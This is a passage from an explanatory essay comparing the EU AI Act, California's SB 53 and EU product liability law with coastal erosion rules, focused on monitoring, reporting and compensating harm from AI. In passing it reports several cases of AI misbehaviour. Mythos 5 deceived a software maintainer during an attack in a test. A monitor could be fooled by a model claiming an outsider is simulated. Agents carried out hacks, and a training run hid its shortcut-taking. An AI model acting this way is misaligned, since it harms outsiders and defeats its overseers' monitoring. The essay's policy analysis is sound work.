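The last two dates are less clear in the law than in the table. The amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not the chapter on monitoring and reporting duties, which formally took effect in August 2026. Until the definition applies, no system legally counts as high-risk, so those duties apply to no system. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident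 reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

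### Measuring the neighbor

Ocean Isle's surveyors measure the town's own shore and about two miles of Holden Beach, across the inlet. The AI Act has no close equivalent. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyze how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal some of the problems that arise when separate agents share a budget.

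The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include managing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which can protect bystanders. But a provider does not have to find out who else its system affects or measure how those people are doing. A navigation app probably isn't high-risk, because the act's road traffic category covers safety components used to manage and operate road traffic. Even if it were, the noise and delay in a town like Leonia, New Jersey, would probably not count as harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

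AI regulators have much better access to the product itself. They can demand documentation and training data, and can obtain source code if other checks prove insufficient. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, supervises many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can appoint independent experts and make a company that breaks the rules pay for the investigation. This arrangement is more independent than the monitoring at Ocean Isle, which the town's own consultants do.

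Companies also monitor models before release. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI reported that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A monitor can still miss harm to an outsider if it accepts a model's claim that the outsider is simulated, as some of Anthropic's monitors would have done.

Displaced harm from AI is also harder to locate than missing sand. Surveyors can use a littoral cell to work out roughly where sand could have gone, and at Ocean City they traced it to a few shoals and beaches. AI has no agreed equivalent, because the boundary depends on how each harm travels. It might be the roads around a highway exit for a navigation app, or every outside account, computer and person contacted for an agent, in which case a log of those contacts could serve as a survey. Neither boundary would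 help with a faulty shortcut in computer code, which other programmers might copy into products the developer has never heard of.

### Baselines and thresholds

North Carolina requires a baseline for the shore near a groin, while AI developers mostly record a baseline for the model itself. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to include a monitoring plan, and the Commission has until September 2027 to provide a template. These documents can help show whether a model has changed, but not whether conditions outside it have changed, such as traffic in a nearby town.

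A baseline record of other people's conditions matters most when harm builds up gradually. Leonia had to rely heavily on a traffic report from 1998, which could not show how much traffic navigation apps had added. Preserving evidence matters more when harm is sudden, as in Mythos 5's attack, which people could recognize without an earlier survey. The AI Act helps by requiring providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation.

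The act's threshold for reporting is a "serious incident", which covers:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days if somebody died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It must then investigate and correct the problem. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

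Ocean Isle had to respond once the shoreline eroded past a set line, whatever the cause. Under the AI Act, a provider does not have to report harm until it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This avoids reports of accidents unrelated to AI, but it lets the company with the most to lose make the first judgment about whether its system caused the harm.

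Gradual harm can stay below these thresholds indefinitely. In the earlier example of a congested highway, 200 residents each lost 15 minutes in one hour of traffic, a total of 50 hours. This is unlikely to count as a serious incident, however many days it continues. SB 53 is narrower still, defining catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Its reporting duty also covers some cases of death or injury involving stolen or out-of-control models, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

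Probably neither law would have required a report on the attack in AISI's test, because the attack caused no serious harm and Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer rather than its own developer. A duty to report near misses like this would be worth adding, since they are useful warnings. Regulators can sometimes act without such a report. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

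SB 53 also requires a large developer to choose thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state does not have to approve them, whereas North Carolina must find a groin's plan adequate before granting a permit. A developer that significantly changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A similar rule would have been useful at Ocean Isle, where the town redrew its threshold after construction. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan.

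### Withdrawal and recall

The AI Act is stricter about removal deadlines than North Carolina's law. When a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The town of Ocean Isle still had no deadline 18 months after a survey found the damage. Under the Act, authorities can also order changes to a high-risk system that follows every rule but still endangers people.

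If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the company can easily remove it by switching it off, although customers would lose the service. Removing a coastal structure can require moving rock.

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can no longer fully withdraw the model. Anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A recall could stop the company from offering more downloads, but it could not remove the copies people already have. North Carolina can require a plan to remove a groin because the structure stays where the town built it. For published weights, the equivalent decision has to come before release, while the developer can still withhold them.

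### Returning what was lost

At Assateague, the Corps has to keep returning sand because the jetties keep diverting it. The closest equivalent for AI is a company's duty to keep its software safe after selling it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a company that can still update its software is liable for damage caused by a faulty update or by the lack of one needed for safety. This gives the company a continuing reason to fix the source of the harm.

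Fixing the source does not restore what people have already lost. The directive's closest equivalent to returning sand to an eroded beach is compensation for a person whose files are destroyed by a defective program, which can include the cost of recovering them. Other losses cannot be restored, though a court could award a maintainer money for the hours spent dealing with an agent's deception.

Sand bypassing also works because the Corps knows which beach is short of sand. A developer could compensate people harmed by its model only if someone had identified them. The AI Office's fines do not compensate them either, because the money goes into the EU's general budget.

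### Negligence, strict liability and product defects

The Montauk owners lost because they could not show that the town was responsible for the jetties' effects. The kind of liability determines how much an injured person must prove about responsibility.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a $1 million security filter would prevent $5 million of expected harm. A developer that leaves it out has probably been negligent and must pay for the resulting damage. If the developer installs the filter and an accident happens anyway, the victim will probably receive nothing. Under strict liability, the developer pays in both cases, so it has a reason to look for precautions a court would never have thought of, and to hold back a product that remains dangerous after every reasonable precaution.

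The EU directive lies between the two. An injured person has to show that a company's product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the company was careless. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Any injured individual can claim, including a bystander who never used the product.

Claimants also get help with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, for instance by failing to keep logs the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

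These rules would have helped the Montauk owners, who had to deal with questions of intent. Under them, a software company that can still send updates remains liable for those updates, whereas the town escaped liability partly because it had given up control of the jetties.

Many losses remain outside the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but excludes these:

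- purely financial loss
- breaches of privacy, and discrimination
- damage to property or data used for work (property is excluded only if its use is exclusively professional)

Under rules like these, a Leonia resident delayed by app traffic would have no claim, and neither would a maintainer who lost only time to an agent. Companies would have no claim either, because only individuals can claim. Other national laws may cover some of these losses.

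The directive also exempts a manufacturer that never put its product on the market, so harm during testing could fall outside it. Another defense applies if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. AI companies might argue that a model's behavior was unforeseeable, but it is unclear how far this defense would help them, because the directive's introduction states that a manufacturer should remain liable for a product it designed to be able to develop unexpected behavior.

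Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A business that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable. Some published model weights may qualify, which would protect a hobbyist but leave the victim with nobody to sue if an anonymous user did the damage.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Claims normally expire ten years after a product is placed on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly. EU countries must put the directive into their own law, and not all will be on time. Austria's government had not presented a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People there may have to wait for the new protections, because an individual usually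 cannot enforce a directive directly against a company.

### Mixed causes and scattered victims

Several companies may contribute to one AI accident. If a defective model and a defective program it controls together destroy $100,000 of someone's property, and both manufacturers are liable under the directive, the owner can collect the whole amount from either one. The manufacturers can then argue over their shares. This is simpler for the victim than the Section 111 formula for federal harbors, which requires an estimate of how much erosion would have happened anyway. However, the company with the most money may pay first for another company's mistake.

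Small losses spread over many people are harder to recover. A resident who loses a few minutes a day has little reason to hire a lawyer, even where the law allows a claim. The AI Act lets consumer organizations bring some cases on behalf of groups, but people affected by a technology may not be its consumers. Westhampton's owners could organize by forming a village, but people harmed by the same AI system may live in different countries and never learn of one another.

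In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims under national law easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the damage. By supporting claims under national law, it could have helped people recover some losses that product liability doesn't cover.

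The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in October 2025. It had announced the withdrawal that February, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). A European Parliament committee had also called the directive premature and unnecessary.

Attacks by AI agents have reopened the argument over liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should be responsible for harm, including harm done before a product reaches the market. In October 2026, Socialist members of the European Parliament asked for the directive to be revived, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability law that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her argument is weaker because the act doesn't compensate injured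 people. Anyone can complain to a regulator under the act, but a successful complaint leads only to orders or fines.

SB 53 has a similar limit because only California's attorney general can seek its penalties. Several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

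### When the damage exceeds what the developer can pay

North Carolina requires proof of funds before a town builds a groin, because a right to sue is worth little if the defendant has no money. The North Carolina General Assembly also bars the town from paying for the groin with general obligation bonds that voters have not approved. AI developers face no comparable requirements in the EU or under SB 53. The EU's product liability directive allows countries to set up funds for victims of insolvent companies, but it does not require such funds or make companies buy insurance.

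In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI because he considers both abnormally dangerous, a category American courts already use for activities such as blasting. Victims would not have to prove a defect. He also wants developers to carry liability insurance and to pay punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) even if nobody acted maliciously.

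Suppose a developer has $2 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. A precaution costing $20 million a year would halve the risk, preventing $50 million of expected damage a year. But the developer can never pay more than $2 billion, so victims would receive at most 2 cents for each dollar lost, and the precaution would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $1 million a year. Strict liability alone would not make the precaution profitable.

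Compulsory insurance raises the amount at stake. If insurers charge the expected cost of claims and lower the price when a developer reduces the risk, the precaution would save the developer:

| Total money available for claims | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $5 million |
| $40 billion | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million |

The developer breaks even at $40 billion. An insurer might refuse to promise that much, since one accident could ruin it, and some disasters would be too large for any insurer. Weil proposes using smaller accidents to address this. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Its victims could sue, but the same behavior in a more capable system might have led to a disaster that no one could pay for.

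Suppose the developer's model also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million accident through the same flaw. The developer could not pay for about $98 million of the disaster's expected yearly damage. Adding $980 million in punitive damages to each small accident would cost the developer an average of $98 million a year. Halving both risks would then save it about $50 million, so the $20 million precaution would be worth buying.

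This works in theory, but a $980 million penalty for a $10 million accident is a ratio of 98 to 1. The US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio will satisfy the Constitution. Courts would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would produce roughly a tenfold error in the penalty.

Another problem is that a developer could avoid the penalty by preventing only the small accidents and leaving the larger risk in place, much as the penalty in Google's training run reduced talk of shortcuts but apparently not the shortcuts themselves. Weil tries to prevent this by setting the highest penalties where preventing the small accident would also have done most to prevent the disaster. That is the right test, but a court could apply it only if it understood why the model had failed. Anthropic could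 not identify a single cause for Mythos 5's behavior even with full access to the model.

Other critics doubt that insurers would make AI safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point to cybersecurity, where insurance has improved companies' defenses less than its supporters hoped. Insurers need past claims to tell which precautions work, and advanced AI has produced few. Strict liability could also discourage useful products, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused while keeping only part of the benefit. Subsidies could correct this in principle, but governments would have to estimate the benefit.

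Compulsory insurance therefore seems most useful for accidents that a developer and its insurer could pay for, such as damage to homes or computer networks. Like a bond for a groin, it would ensure that the money exists before anyone is hurt. The threat of a lawsuit adds little incentive to prevent larger disasters, because a developer cannot pay more than it has, so regulators would have to require precautions directly.
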